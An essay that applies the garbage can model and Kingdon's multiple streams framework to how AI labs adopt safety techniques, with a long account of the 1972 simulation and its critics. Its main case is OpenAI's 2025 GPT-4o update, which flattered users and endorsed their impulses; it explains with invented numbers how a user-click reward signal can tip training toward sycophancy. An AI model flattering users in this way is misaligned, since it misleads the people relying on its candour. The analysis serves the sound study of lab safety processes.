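# How AI labs come to adopt safety techniques: problems, ready-made solutions, people and timing

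## How organizations choose, and why AI labs may fit the theory

AI safety techniques are methods for getting an AI system to behave as its developers intend, or for detecting when it does not. Frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable systems, use some of these techniques to train models and others to test them or monitor them after deployment. Many more exist only in research papers. Which techniques the labs adopt, and when, depends partly on how they make decisions.

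In the ordinary picture of how a lab adopts a safety technique, the lab first notices a problem with its model, then its staff gather and compare possible remedies, and management picks the best. In a second picture, a researcher has already built the remedy, for another purpose or out of curiosity. Then a scandal breaks or a launch date approaches, the lab has to do something, and someone present happens to know the technique.

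Two theories of organizational choice describe decisions of the second kind. Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published the garbage can model in 1972, drawing on studies of universities. In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon adapted it to explain how the US federal government comes to take up an issue, and his version is now called the multiple streams framework. No published study appears to apply either theory to how AI labs adopt safety techniques. The closest work is probably *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), in which Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues compare AI developers with the organizations behind the *Challenger* and Boeing 737 MAX disasters and remark that researchers have paid far less attention to AI developers as organizations than to the capabilities of their systems. Applying the two theories to lab decisions is therefore a new interpretation,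 and it needs an argument for each case.

### What counts as adoption

Adoption here means a lab's decision to use a technique in training, testing or running a model that people use. A lab can publish research on a technique without adopting it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the episode, reports that the company had research under way on related behavior, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet made that work part of its process for approving releases.

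The same account gives a fairly complete description of how a chatbot reaches the public. Developers start with a base model, which has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. They train it further on good example answers, written by people or by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the version that trains a model to give answers people rate higher. OpenAI mixes several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the finished model's behavior.

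The candidate model then goes through tests. Some are standard question sets on mathematics, coding or conversation. Experienced staff also talk with the model at length to see whether anything feels wrong, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations follow, and for the most capable models these include testing whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Finally, a small number of ordinary users try the new version, and the company compares their reactions with those of people using the old one.

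Only some of these tests are launch-blocking checks, where a failure should stop the release. In spring 2025, OpenAI's blocking checks mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. It used its measurements of deception and hallucination (confident false statements) more to track progress. A lab can therefore partly adopt a technique by running a test without having to act on the result. Labs also have frequent opportunities to adopt techniques. OpenAI, for example, made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly a year.

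### The garbage can model

*A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) starts from what it calls an organized anarchy, meaning an organization, or part of one, with three properties.

- **Problematic preferences.** Members hold goals that are vague or inconsistent with one another. The organization "discovers preferences through action more than it acts on the basis of preferences".
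- **Unclear technology.** The word refers to the organization's own way of working, whatever its products. Members do not really understand why their procedures succeed or fail, and they get by on trial and error and on lessons from past accidents.
- **Fluid participation.** People vary in how much time and effort they give to different matters, and the group that decides one question may differ from the group that decides the next.

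Four largely independent streams run through an organization of this sort: problems, solutions, participants and choice opportunities. Problems are whatever worries people inside or outside the organization, from pay and status to a crisis in the news. Participants come and go, often more because of other demands on their time than because of the decision itself. Choice opportunities are occasions when others expect the organization to decide something, such as signing a contract, filling a post or spending a budget.

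The remaining stream is solutions, and this is where the theory departs furthest from common sense. Cohen and his coauthors call a solution "somebody's product" and give the computer as an example. They describe it as "an answer actively looking for a question". Somebody had made the machine and wanted it used, and a firm might come to see its payroll as a problem only once a payroll machine was on offer. On the ordinary view, the firm has trouble with its payroll first, then looks for help and discovers computers. In the theory, a solution has to exist and have backers, but it need not solve anything.

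The garbage can of the title is the choice opportunity. Participants throw problems and solutions into it as they produce them, and what the decision is about depends on what is in the can at the time and which other cans are nearby. At an AI lab, for example, managers could call a launch review to set a release date, and one person might bring a worry about flattery, another team a new evaluation, and others a dispute over staffing. The decision may solve one of these problems, but it may also be made before a problem reaches the meeting or after the problem has moved to another one. The paper's computer simulation produced many decisions of the last two kinds.

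Cohen and his coauthors concede that the streams are not completely independent. This matters for AI labs because many safety researchers choose a topic with a problem already in mind, which ties solutions to problems from the start. The theory can still hold if a lab adopts the resulting technique to address a different problem from the one that prompted the research, or adopts it years later.

### Kingdon's version for government

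Kingdon studied decisions on a larger scale. He interviewed more than 240 participants in federal policy-making, mostly in transport and health, according to the political scientist Gary Mucciaroni. Kingdon kept the idea of independent streams but regrouped them into three. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain these at length in *Multiple streams analysis*.

The problem stream contains the many conditions that officials could attend to, though they take only a few seriously. A disaster or scandal can move an issue up, but the effect tends to fade unless the event confirms a worry people already had. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals over years. The extracts from Kingdon's book in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* describe this community as a "primeval soup", in which researchers, staffers and lobbyists suggest ideas over lunch and in papers, and combine and amend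 them. The ideas that survive are usually feasible, affordable, compatible with the specialists' values and likely to appeal to the public and decision-makers. The politics stream covers whether the people in power have the motive and the opportunity to act, which changes with the national mood, pressure from interest groups and changes of government.

A window is a short period in which a problem, a solution and the will to act can be joined, or "coupled" in Kingdon's term. Coupling usually takes an entrepreneur, whom DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis define in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* as someone who invests considerable time, energy and resources in getting a change made. Entrepreneurs have their proposal ready and wait for a problem to attach it to. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Cairney and Zahariadis add that officials may give a problem sustained attention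 only once they know that a solution exists. If that is also true inside companies, the techniques available to a lab influence which defects its managers treat as urgent.

Applying this framework to an AI lab stretches it in two ways. First, Kingdon built it to explain which issues governments take up, not what they decide. Adopting a safety technique is a decision, so applying the framework here depends on later scholars' extension of it to decisions, which DeLeo and colleagues recount. They also note that the framework's users often define its terms loosely. Second, the framework was built for governments, and a lab is a company. It has no elections, so something else has to take the place of politics, and the best candidates are leadership priorities, competition and public mood.

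In an AI lab, leadership priorities are the closest equivalent to a change of government. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a "superalignment" team, formed to keep far more capable future systems under control. Tech Brew, summarizing an investigation by *The New Yorker*, reported that the team actually received around 1 to 2 percent. Even a good technique is unlikely to be adopted if its backers lack computing power.

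OpenAI "may adjust" its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to a line from its revised safety framework quoted in Fortune (2025). A rival's launch can therefore change which precautions OpenAI considers acceptable, even if the risk from its own model hasn't changed.

Public mood shifted sharply in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction, and *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a surge of attention in the following days. On the day of the resignation, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane, endorsed four California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) and admitted that the company had previously declined to back some of them. His "window" concerns legislation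 rather than a lab's adoption of a technique, but the reversal is still instructive because accounts of its cause differ. Lehane attributed it to a jump in AI capabilities. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), researchers and other employees said they had helped push OpenAI away from resisting regulation. Both may be true. Staff opinion also belongs in the politics stream, roughly where Kingdon put interest groups, because the best researchers are scarce enough to have leverage over their employers.

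### How well the labs fit

The theory's account of preferences is a good fit for AI labs in one area and a doubtful fit in others. OpenAI wants its models' answers to be correct, helpful, safe, pleasing to users and in line with its Model Spec, the company's published description of how a model should behave. These aims can conflict. Before the April 2025 update was released, most test results looked good and trial users liked the new version, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. Management relied on the test results and user feedback and released it. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI decided that personality problems should block a launch. It learned how much it cared about avoiding flattery by releasing a model that flattered users, which is very close to what Cohen and his coauthors meant by discovering preferences through action.

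Open disagreement among staff is weaker evidence of unclear goals than it looks, because people can also disagree about a clear goal. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that when Coxon resigned with a warning that the industry might be heading for disaster, several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed the warning. But when the OpenAI scientist Zoë Hitzig resigned in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT, as Tech Brew (2026) reported, the purpose of the advertising was clearly to raise revenue. Labs have a revenue goal, which gives managers a way to rank options that a university president lacks.

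Unclear technology fits better. OpenAI said the failed update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but together may have tipped the model into flattery. That was an "early assessment", and the company knew its own training process better than anyone else did. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), went further in an essay for *The Atlantic*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that "OpenAI has thrived by trial and error (which it calls 'iterative deployment')". The 1972 article also uses the phrase "trial and error" to describe how an organized anarchy works. However, Robinson was leaving in protest, and much ordinary engineering also proceeds by trial and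 error.

The political scientist Baumgartner (2017) reminds students in *Questions for week 4, Kingdon and Cohen, March, and Olsen* that the theory is not meant for settings where the tasks are clear or the technology is well understood. This limit probably excludes much of a lab's work. A team trying to raise a model's score on coding problems knows what it wants and can measure whether it has succeeded, while a team trying to make the model honest has a less clear goal and more difficulty measuring success.

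There is plenty of evidence of fluid participation, at least at OpenAI. Gizmodo lists several safety leaders who left from 2024 onwards, beginning with Jan Leike, whose superalignment team was dissolved when he left. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged safety into research. After three and a half years, Robinson counted himself among the longest-serving employees. Reporters rarely write about people who stay, so a list of exits doesn't show the rate of turnover. Participation can also be fluid when staff stay but turn their attention elsewhere. People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April 2025, but the testers did not flag it explicitly because some of them were more concerned with changes in tone and style.

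Hierarchy is the feature of AI labs that fits the theory worst. OpenAI's management can stop work and dismiss people. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the company paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August 2026, and Curi reports that it fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI has also added written procedures. In May 2026 it published a governance framework that compares its safety practices with Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026), and Lehane describes an alignment evaluation that Astra had to go through before wider use inside the company. An executive who can make a test part of the release process does not have to wait for the streams to meet. But executives do have to keep their researchers. Curi notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25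 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticized.

Cohen and his coauthors wrote that the three properties are found in any organization "in part-part of the time", and that the theory covers some, but not all, of what almost any organization does. They name pure research as an activity in which these conditions should not be eliminated, and several frontier labs began as research labs. OpenAI's account of the 2025 update hints at which of a lab's decisions the theory covers. The company's review of general model behavior had been less robust and less formal than its review of the risks it already tracked. Garbage can decisions would probably arise mainly where a problem is new and nobody is yet responsible for the procedure for handling it, and less often in areas such as testing for biological weapons.

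### The four dates, and the evidence for them

A theory that applies to part of any organization, part of the time, is hard to refute. Its defenders can always assign an orderly decision to the other part. To guard against this, each case needs a record of four dates:

1. when the technique was usable;
2. when people inside the lab knew of the problem;
3. what opened the decision, and when;
4. who carried the technique into the decision, and when that person joined or left.

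The ordinary picture is correct if the lab knew of the problem first and its staff then looked for or built the technique. The second picture gains support if the technique was ready well before the problem became pressing and one of its backers was present when the lab came to decide. The dates alone cannot settle a case, because a careful manager may also choose a ready-made technique after comparing it with others.

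The sycophancy tests that OpenAI began adding to its release process in 2025 are a fair example of how much of this record an outsider can fill in. OpenAI's account is unusually candid, but it contains only one of the four dates, that of the opening event, when OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. OpenAI had known about the problem for "a while". It mentioned related research without dating it or explaining whether that research had already produced a usable test, and it named nobody who argued for adding one.

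Firms write blog posts after the event, with their reputations at stake, which makes the posts less reliable. System cards, the reports that labs publish alongside major models, are closer to the decision and record which tests the lab ran. But labs have less reason to record which tests they considered and dropped, or who pressed for the ones they kept. Coverage is also uneven. OpenAI issues system cards for big launches, but it expected the April 2025 update to be subtle, did not announce it proactively, and later conceded that the release notes contained too little information. A technique introduced in a minor update may leave no public trace.

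Recollections fill some of these gaps, but they can be unreliable. Cohen and his coauthors observed that people in organizations interpret what they are doing, and what they have done, while they are doing it. A participant may thus sincerely remember a search for a remedy that never took place. Interests also matter, since people who resign in protest have a case to make and those who stay have jobs to protect. In *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026), Robinson told NPR that OpenAI's culture was broken, and his view of its launches should be read with that in mind. Some written records don't exist at all. According to Tech Brew, the independent investigation into the allegations behind the attempted removal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ended without a written report. Kingdon could question more than 240 participants, whereas the evidence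 on AI labs consists largely of what companies and departing employees have chosen to publish.

These gaps probably bias the record toward the garbage can reading. A technique must exist by the time a paper on it is published, and a lab must know of a problem by the time it first admits it publicly, but both dates could be earlier. Researchers want credit for a technique and tend to publish it early, while a company gains little from disclosing a defect early. Public sources therefore tend to make techniques look older, relative to the problems they met, than they were. If a technique appears only a few months before the problem, the order proves very little. A lead of several years is much harder to explain by late disclosure.

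## The garbage can model step by step

Cohen and colleagues used a computer simulation to study how often an organization would solve problems when the four streams meet this way, and whether a different structure would help. They printed the program at the end of their 1972 article. The theory's best-known finding, that organizations make most of their decisions without solving a problem, comes from that program. Researchers who later rebuilt it found that it did not quite do what the article described.

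### The rules

Each run lasts 20 periods, with ten decision makers present throughout. In each of the first ten periods, one choice opens and two problems arrive, for a total of 10 choices and 20 problems. The decision makers put "energy" (roughly, time and attention) into choices, and together they have 5.5 units of it per period. The program multiplies this by a "solution coefficient" of 0.6, leaving 3.3 units of effective energy, the amount that counts toward a decision.

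Every problem needs 1.1 units of effective energy under a light load, 2.2 under a moderate load and 3.3 under a heavy one. The 20 problems together therefore need 22, 44 or 66 units. The organization can spend 66 units over a whole run, so in principle it has enough under every load.

Three rules connect people, problems and choices.

1. **Adding energy.** A choice requires the sum of what all the problems currently attached to it need. The energy people spend on a choice stays there and accumulates. The organization makes the choice as soon as the accumulated energy equals or exceeds the current requirement.
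2. **Moving people.** Each person works on one choice per period. The program sends everyone to the open choice that looked closest to a decision at the end of the previous period, meaning the one with the smallest gap between energy required and energy spent.
3. **Moving problems.** The program also attaches each problem to one choice per period, again the one closest to a decision, leaving the problem's own requirement out of the comparison.

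The rules don't match problems to choices by subject. A worry about a model's honesty could end up in a decision about office space if that decision was nearly finished. Cohen and his coauthors said that the rules captured key features of what they had observed in universities. In *Garbage Can in the Lab*, Knudsen, Warglien and Yi (2012) remark that the article gives little justification for the second rule, although it would suit short-sighted people who look for the decision closest to being finished and ignore what everyone else is about to do.

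Two structures limit the movement. The access structure determines which problems may attach to which choices, and the decision structure determines which people may work on them. Each takes one of three forms:

- **Open** ("unsegmented" in the article): any problem, or any person, can go to any choice.
- **Hierarchical:** problems, people and choices have ranks. The two top problems can attach to all ten choices, while the two lowest can attach only to the least important choice. The most important choice therefore admits only the two top problems. The same principle applies to people.
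- **Specialized:** each problem can go to only one choice, and each choice admits only two problems. Each person likewise has a single choice to work on.

The simulation also varies whether senior people have more energy than junior people, less, or the same amount. Three access structures, three decision structures, three energy distributions and three loads give 81 kinds of organization. Cohen and his coauthors ran each kind with four combinations of arrival orders for choices and problems, for a total of 324 runs.

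### Resolution, oversight and flight

Under these rules an organization can arrive at a decision in three ways.

A **decision by resolution** solves the problems attached to the choice. People work on the choice, possibly for several periods, until they have spent enough energy to solve those problems. This is what most people mean by making a decision.

A **decision by oversight** happens when a choice comes up while the existing problems are attached to other choices, and people have the energy to decide quickly. They make the choice without attending to any problem. "Oversight" here means overlooking something, not supervision.

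In a **decision by flight**, problems are attached to a choice, and for some time people fail to solve them. Then a more attractive choice comes along and the problems move to it. Since they no longer hold up the original choice, the organization can make it. The problems remain unsolved, and the same people or others now face them as part of the other choice.

Sometimes a few problems leave a choice and people solve the rest. The article counts these mixed cases as resolution, which by its own account slightly exaggerates how common resolution is.

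Oversight and flight can look identical from outside, since both produce a decision without solving a problem. They differ in whether the problem was ever discussed. When a company launches a product with a known defect, an outsider usually cannot tell whether the reviewers never discussed the defect or discussed it at length and then referred it to a working group.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI lab has two people who each supply 0.6 units of effective energy per period, and two problems that need 1.5 units each. The figures are invented. A newly opened choice needs no energy until a problem attaches to it, as in Knudsen and colleagues' version of the model.

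In period 1, a launch review opens as the only available choice, so both people and both problems go there. The people contribute 1.2 of the 3.0 units required, leaving a gap of 1.8. In period 2, the lab opens a revision of its safety policy, with a gap of zero. Both people move to the revision because it looks closer to done. Both problems move too, because the gap excluding a problem's own 1.5 units is 0.3 at the launch review and zero at the revision.

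| Period | Choice | Energy spent so far | Energy required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Launch review | 1.2 | 3.0 | Stays open |
| 2 | Launch review | 1.2 | 0 | Passes by flight |
| 2 | Policy revision | 1.2 | 3.0 | Stays open |
| 3 | Policy revision | 2.4 | 3.0 | Stays open |
| 4 | Policy revision | 3.6 | 3.0 | Resolves both problems |

The launch passes in period 2 with nobody working on it. The problems that had been holding it up are no longer attached to it, so the 1.2 units left from period 1 are more than enough. The lab solves both problems two periods later, through the policy revision.

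If a second launch review opens in period 3, the problems and employees all move again. The policy revision has had 1.2 units spent on it and now needs none, so it too passes by flight, and the lab has launched a model and revised its policy without solving either problem. If no other decision opens, the second launch review resolves both problems in period 5. If a new decision opens every period, the lab never solves them, no matter how hard its two employees work.

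Suppose the problems have no access to the first launch review, perhaps because its terms of reference don't cover them. Both people attend but have nothing to solve, so the launch passes by oversight in period 1. The problems stay unattached for a period, attach to the policy revision when it opens, and are solved in period 4, as before.

A launch-blocking check would do the reverse and tie the problems to the launch review. In period 2 the two people still leave for the policy revision, which has no problems and passes by oversight. They come back in period 3 and finish the launch review in period 4, solving both problems. The lab launches two periods later than it did when the decision was made by flight. But the check doesn't tie the people to the review, so if new choices kept opening, the people would keep leaving for them and the launch would wait.

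### What the 324 runs produced

On average, organizations in the simulation left 1.0 of their 10 choices unmade and 12.3 of their 20 problems unsolved. Of the choices they made, 40 percent resolved problems, and the rest were made by flight or oversight. The share that resolved problems varied a great deal with the load and the access structure.

| Share of choices that resolved problems | Open access | Hierarchical access | Specialized access | All |
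|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light load | 38% | 61% | 65% | 55% |
| Moderate load | 4% | 27% | 60% | 30% |
| Heavy load | 35% | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| All loads | 26% | 37% | 58% | 40% |

Specialized access does best because each problem can go to only one choice and so cannot move to another. Under a light load, the organization has three times the energy its problems require, yet nearly half its choices still resolve no problems, so a lack of energy does not explain the failures under other kinds of access.

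The most extreme case comes from the article's one application, to universities under financial pressure. Cohen and his coauthors represent a small, rich college by open access and an open decision structure. Every decision the college makes in good times, when the load is light, resolves problems, but none does when bad times begin and the load becomes moderate. Under a light load, the two problems that arrive each period need 2.2 units and the staff have 3.3, so the staff resolve them at once. Under a moderate load, two problems need 4.4 units, which is more than the staff have. The first choice stays unfinished, the next one opens, and newer choices keep drawing away both people and problems. When the tenth and last choice opens, all 20 unresolved problems end up in it. They need 44 units, and the staff can supply only 36.3 in the remaining periods.

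In this model, an organization can go from solving all its problems to solving none when they become somewhat harder, even if the same people keep working at the same rate. By the article's own account, the application to colleges rests on a long chain of assumptions about them, so it illustrates a mechanism but is not evidence about real colleges.

Important choices were less likely to resolve problems than unimportant ones. Organizations with at least one hierarchical structure made 86 percent of the important choices that opened early, and 65 percent of those that opened late, by flight or oversight, neither of which resolves problems. For unimportant choices the figures were 54 and 60 percent. Cohen and his coauthors connect this with the way important choices in complex organizations "often appear to just happen".

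In the garbage can model, a choice's importance is a rank that determines which problems and people may enter it. The program doesn't represent high stakes or the extra care they might bring. Under hierarchical access, the top choice admits two problems and the bottom one admits all twenty, so the top choice often has none to solve. The launch of a major AI model would resemble an important choice in this sense only if the lab let few kinds of problem into the review.

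Important problems fared better than important choices. With hierarchical access, organizations solved between 44 and 48 percent of problems that were important, early or both, but only 25 percent of those that were unimportant and late. Cohen and his coauthors note that this priority emerged from the model's rules without being programmed in. They also found that people and problems tended to move together from choice to choice, so a decision maker would feel they were always working on the same problems in slightly different settings, mostly without results.

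### The price of restricting access

The simulation suggests that restricting access, the obvious way to keep problems from escaping, causes delays. Cohen and his coauthors tracked how long unsolved problems spent attached to some choice, which they treated as a rough measure of potential conflict, and how long problems spent recognized but attached to nothing, which they called latency. Restricting access generally reduced the time unsolved problems spent attached to choices and increased latency. Fewer problems competed for attention at any time, but they waited longer to get it, and in most cases decisions took longer too.

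The launch example shows the same trade-off on a small scale. With open access, the two problems each spend four periods attached to a choice and none waiting. When the first launch review excludes them, each spends three periods attached and one waiting. The lab solves them at the same time either way, but excluding them leaves the launch review with fewer problems to handle.

Two of the article's universities, both under a moderate load, show it on a larger scale. One has hierarchical structures for problems and people, and the other has specialized structures for both. In the specialized one a larger share of decisions resolves problems, 54 percent against 38. The total time that problems spend attached to choices falls from 210 periods to 158, but the time they spend waiting rises from 25 periods to 127, and the total time that choices stay open goes from 31 to 83. (The spread of energy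 among the staff also differs between the two, so access is not the only cause.)

Restricting which people may work on which choices had roughly the opposite effect. Problems waited less, but they spent longer in contention and decisions took longer. The article says that no organization in the simulation kept both waiting and contention low by solving problems quickly. Its figures contain an exception, the small, rich college in good times, which had neither waiting nor contention. That college had plenty of spare energy, and the exception disappeared when the load rose.

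Whenever labs decide which test results can delay a release, they restrict which problems have access to that decision. At OpenAI in spring 2025, a worry about flattery could not formally be considered in the launch decision and had to wait for another occasion. People inside a lab can easily miss this kind of latency, because meetings go smoothly when the problem that would have disrupted them stays on a list.

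### What the program leaves out

For the question of how labs adopt techniques, the verbal theory and the program differ most seriously in how they treat solutions. The theory treats solutions as a separate stream, but the program represents them only by a coefficient of 0.6, which reduces everyone's energy by the same proportion in every period and for every problem. The program therefore does not model solutions arriving, finding backers, or fitting some problems better than others.

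Cohen and his coauthors acknowledged that they had replaced the stream with something simpler. In a footnote, they report another run in which the coefficient varied over time between 0.1 and 1, and the results agreed with their conclusions. But a changing coefficient still applies to everything at once. Fioretti and Lomi (2008) write in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* that this amounts to replacing a single solution with another at each step. The simulation therefore never tested the claim that solutions go looking for problems, which is the part of the theory that matters most for AI safety techniques. That claim rests on the verbal argument and case studies.

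The headline figures also depend on small details of the code. The printed program gives every new choice a starting requirement of 1.1 units, as if one problem were already attached to it. In the launch example, this one line of code reverses the result, so the lab deals with its problems before launching instead of after. In period 2 the people still move to the policy revision, since its gap of 1.1 is smaller than the launch review's 1.8. The problems stay at the launch review because, not counting each problem's own requirement, the gap is 0.3 there and 1.1 at the revision. The revision passes by oversight, and the people return to the launch review, which resolves both problems in period 4.

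The same line probably explains the odd result that, with open access, far more choices resolved problems under a heavy load than under a moderate one. Under a heavy load, new problems go to the newest choice and stay there, so each choice keeps only its own two problems, and the staff can clear them one by one once no more choices open.

### The dispute of 2001

For almost thirty years, scholars cited the article mainly for its imagery and paid little attention to its simulation. Bendor, Moe and Shotts reran the simulation in *Recycling the Garbage Can* (2001). They reported that its decision makers move "in lockstep patterns" rather than in the loose, shifting encounters the article describes, and concluded that the simulation and the theory are incompatible.

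This happens because of the rule for moving. When structures are open, everyone compares the same choices by the same measure and reaches the same answer, so the whole organization moves to one choice at a time. Fioretti and Lomi accept this criticism and describe two further consequences that Bendor and his coauthors identified. Problems that leave a choice all leave together, so a decision by flight never gives people a smaller problem to solve. The people also leave at the same moment, so the program records a decision with no problems and no participants, like the launch that passed in period 2 of the example.

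*Re-examination of “garbage can model” using multi agent simulator* (Inamizu, 2006) describes a separate rebuild of the model that supports most of this. Decision makers in open structures again move together, but problems join them only occasionally. This fits the hand calculation with the starting value of 1.1, in which the people left and the problems stayed.

Bendor and his coauthors also criticized the verbal theory itself. They argued that it was an inadequate foundation for scientific progress, that its faults had grown worse in March and Olsen's later work on political institutions, and that it needed a fundamental overhaul.

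In *Garbage Cans, New Institutionalism, and the Study of Politics* (2001), Olsen rejected the critics' offer to rescue the garbage can model as alien to the spirit of the work. He thought the critics had a narrow idea of what counts as valuable political science, and that their critique was closer to "unproductive tribal warfare" than to a serious attempt to explore the limits of explaining politics by rational choice of means to ends. Healy's *Crocodile Tears Lie Thick on the Page* (2010) defends the model more harshly, and argues that the critics attacked illustrative simulations few people had cared about because they could not damage the central image.

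Fioretti and Lomi report that Olsen answered the technical criticism by saying the program moved people and problems together on purpose, to convey how members of an organization keep meeting the same problems without solving them. This is a weak defense, because the article presented that pattern as a finding of the simulation, and a pattern the programmers built in isn't a finding. The critics seem to have been right about the program, but a theory can be true even if a simulation misrepresents it. The two sides also disagreed about whether the verbal theory is too loose to test, which was largely an argument about what political science is for.

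### Rebuilding the model

Fioretti and Lomi tried to write a program that followed the verbal theory. Their version has separate people, choice opportunities, solutions and problems that move at random over a grid. When a person, an opportunity and a solution land on the same square with no problem there, the program records a decision by oversight. If a problem is there too, the people solve it only when their ability, multiplied by the quality of the solution, exceeds the problem's difficulty. Otherwise they are stuck until another opportunity passes by and carries a problem away, which counts as flight. A typical run had 100 people, 200 opportunities, 100 solutions and 400 problems.

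They sorted the conclusions of the 1972 article into eight and found support for five:

- Most decisions solve no problem.
- Organizations do worse as problems become harder.
- Many problems stay unsolved for a long time.
- People keep meeting the same problems.
- Important choices resolve fewer problems than unimportant ones.

The fourth finding is the most valuable because nothing in the new program forces people and problems to move together. In one set of runs, about 63 percent of people's encounters with problems were repeat encounters, compared with 13 percent for opportunities and 16 percent for solutions. Problems that block a decision move elsewhere and come up again later.

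Two of the other confirmations are less impressive than they look. Fioretti and Lomi explain that decisions by oversight dominate mainly because three things land on the same square more often than four do. That follows from random movement, whereas real organizations make some effort to bring problems to meetings. Important choices resolve problems less often because everyone has access to the unimportant ones, which follows from how the model defines importance.

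The rebuild did not confirm three of the original's conclusions: that organizations solve important problems first, that the choices they fail to make are mainly the most and least important ones, and that structures interact in complicated ways.

The rebuild also upheld only half of the access trade-off. Restricting access made problems wait longer, as in 1972, but it sharply increased the number of unsolved problems, where Fioretti and Lomi read the original as finding a decrease. The measures are not quite the same, since the 1972 claim was about unsolved problems attached to choices and the rebuild counted all problems left at the end. Still, for anyone designing a review process, the delay is better supported than the reduction in unsolved problems, which is uncertain.

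Fioretti (2009), in *Passing the buck in the garbage can model of organizational choice*, added the option of handing a difficult problem to a colleague. Most decisions still solved no problems, and the few that did were mostly made at low levels of the hierarchy. Fioretti also found that postponing decisions and passing the buck need not harm the organization as a whole.

The results so far come from simulations, but Knudsen and his coauthors also put 64 people in a laboratory, in groups of four. Each group faced 8 choices and 16 problems over ten periods and repeated the task ten times. The participants decided where to put their effort, while the computer moved the problems. They had no reason to disagree, because solving more problems gave their group a better chance of a cash prize. Even so, 62 percent of their decisions were by flight or oversight, compared with 60 percent in the matching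 simulation, and they solved an average of 3.0 problems, compared with 2.6 in the simulation. The groups showed no sign of learning over the ten repetitions. Apparently people can produce garbage can outcomes without any conflict over goals, by failing to coordinate.

The experiment only partly supports the model's rule for how people move. Participants went to the choice closest to completion 57 percent of the time and to the one furthest from it 34 percent of the time. When Knudsen and his coauthors programmed simulated people to choose at random, the organization solved 6.0 problems, about twice as many as the human groups. Much of the trouble in the model therefore comes from everyone moving to the choice that looks closest to completion. The experiment couldn't test whether problems in real organizations move the same way, because a computer controlled the problems in the experiment.

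*On the “yarisugoshi” phenomenon* (Takahashi, 2023) describes three decades of research on yarisugoshi, a Japanese term for letting a task pass by. Takahashi introduced the term to detect decisions by flight through questionnaires. About half of people report experiencing yarisugoshi, and it tends to occur when workloads rise, as the garbage can model would predict. But Takahashi now treats it as an interesting habit whether or not it has anything to do with the model.

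Later modelers have mostly kept the idea but changed how the model works. Two of the 2001 critics presented three models of their own in *Chance, Preferences, and Predictions in Garbage Can Theory* (Bendor and Shotts, 2012). These models can behave chaotically in the short run, but they yield testable predictions that depend on how much people's preferences conflict, what they pay attention to and how often they make mistakes. *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making* (Glynn, Greve and Rao, 2020) treats problems, people and solutions as queues that the model matches at random.

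Random matching gives solutions their own stream, which the 1972 program did not, but it leaves out the person who has spent years on a technique and brings it to every meeting. Fioretti and Lomi noted a related limitation of their rebuild, that any solution can meet any problem. They suggested that future versions let specific solutions attach only to specific problems.

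## Crises and what gets attached to them

AI labs know of more flaws in their models than they are trying to fix at any one time. Kingdon would have called most of these flaws conditions, which people notice and put up with. In his account, a condition becomes a problem only when people come to believe they should do something about it, and three kinds of information tend to convince officials that they should. Indicators are routinely collected figures, such as highway deaths or infant mortality. Focusing events are incidents that officials cannot easily ignore, such as disasters, scandals or the bankruptcy of a major railroad. Feedback is what officials learn from running existing programs, including complaints from the people who use them.

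AI labs have all three, with some differences. A government can usually draw on statistics that an agency has collected for years, but a lab has no figure for a flaw until somebody writes a test for it. Feedback is plentiful, since ChatGPT users can rate answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But if a lab also trains its models on that feedback, the feedback is no longer an independent measure of them. A focusing event at one lab can also force decisions at another.

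Managers can diagnose the same crisis in different ways. When a chatbot encourages someone's bad decision, they can blame the training, the tests or the lack of user settings, and each diagnosis supports a different remedy. Existing remedies probably have an advantage, because the public expects a response within days and a new technique can take months to build.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

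The update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

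Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. The primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks score them 0.5 and 0.9. If training uses only the primary signal, it favors the candid answer. If clicks make up 40 percent of the total, the candid answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training makes flattery more likely. The order flips once clicks count for more than a third of the total. This can happen even if nobody wants a flattering model and each signal looks sensible alone.

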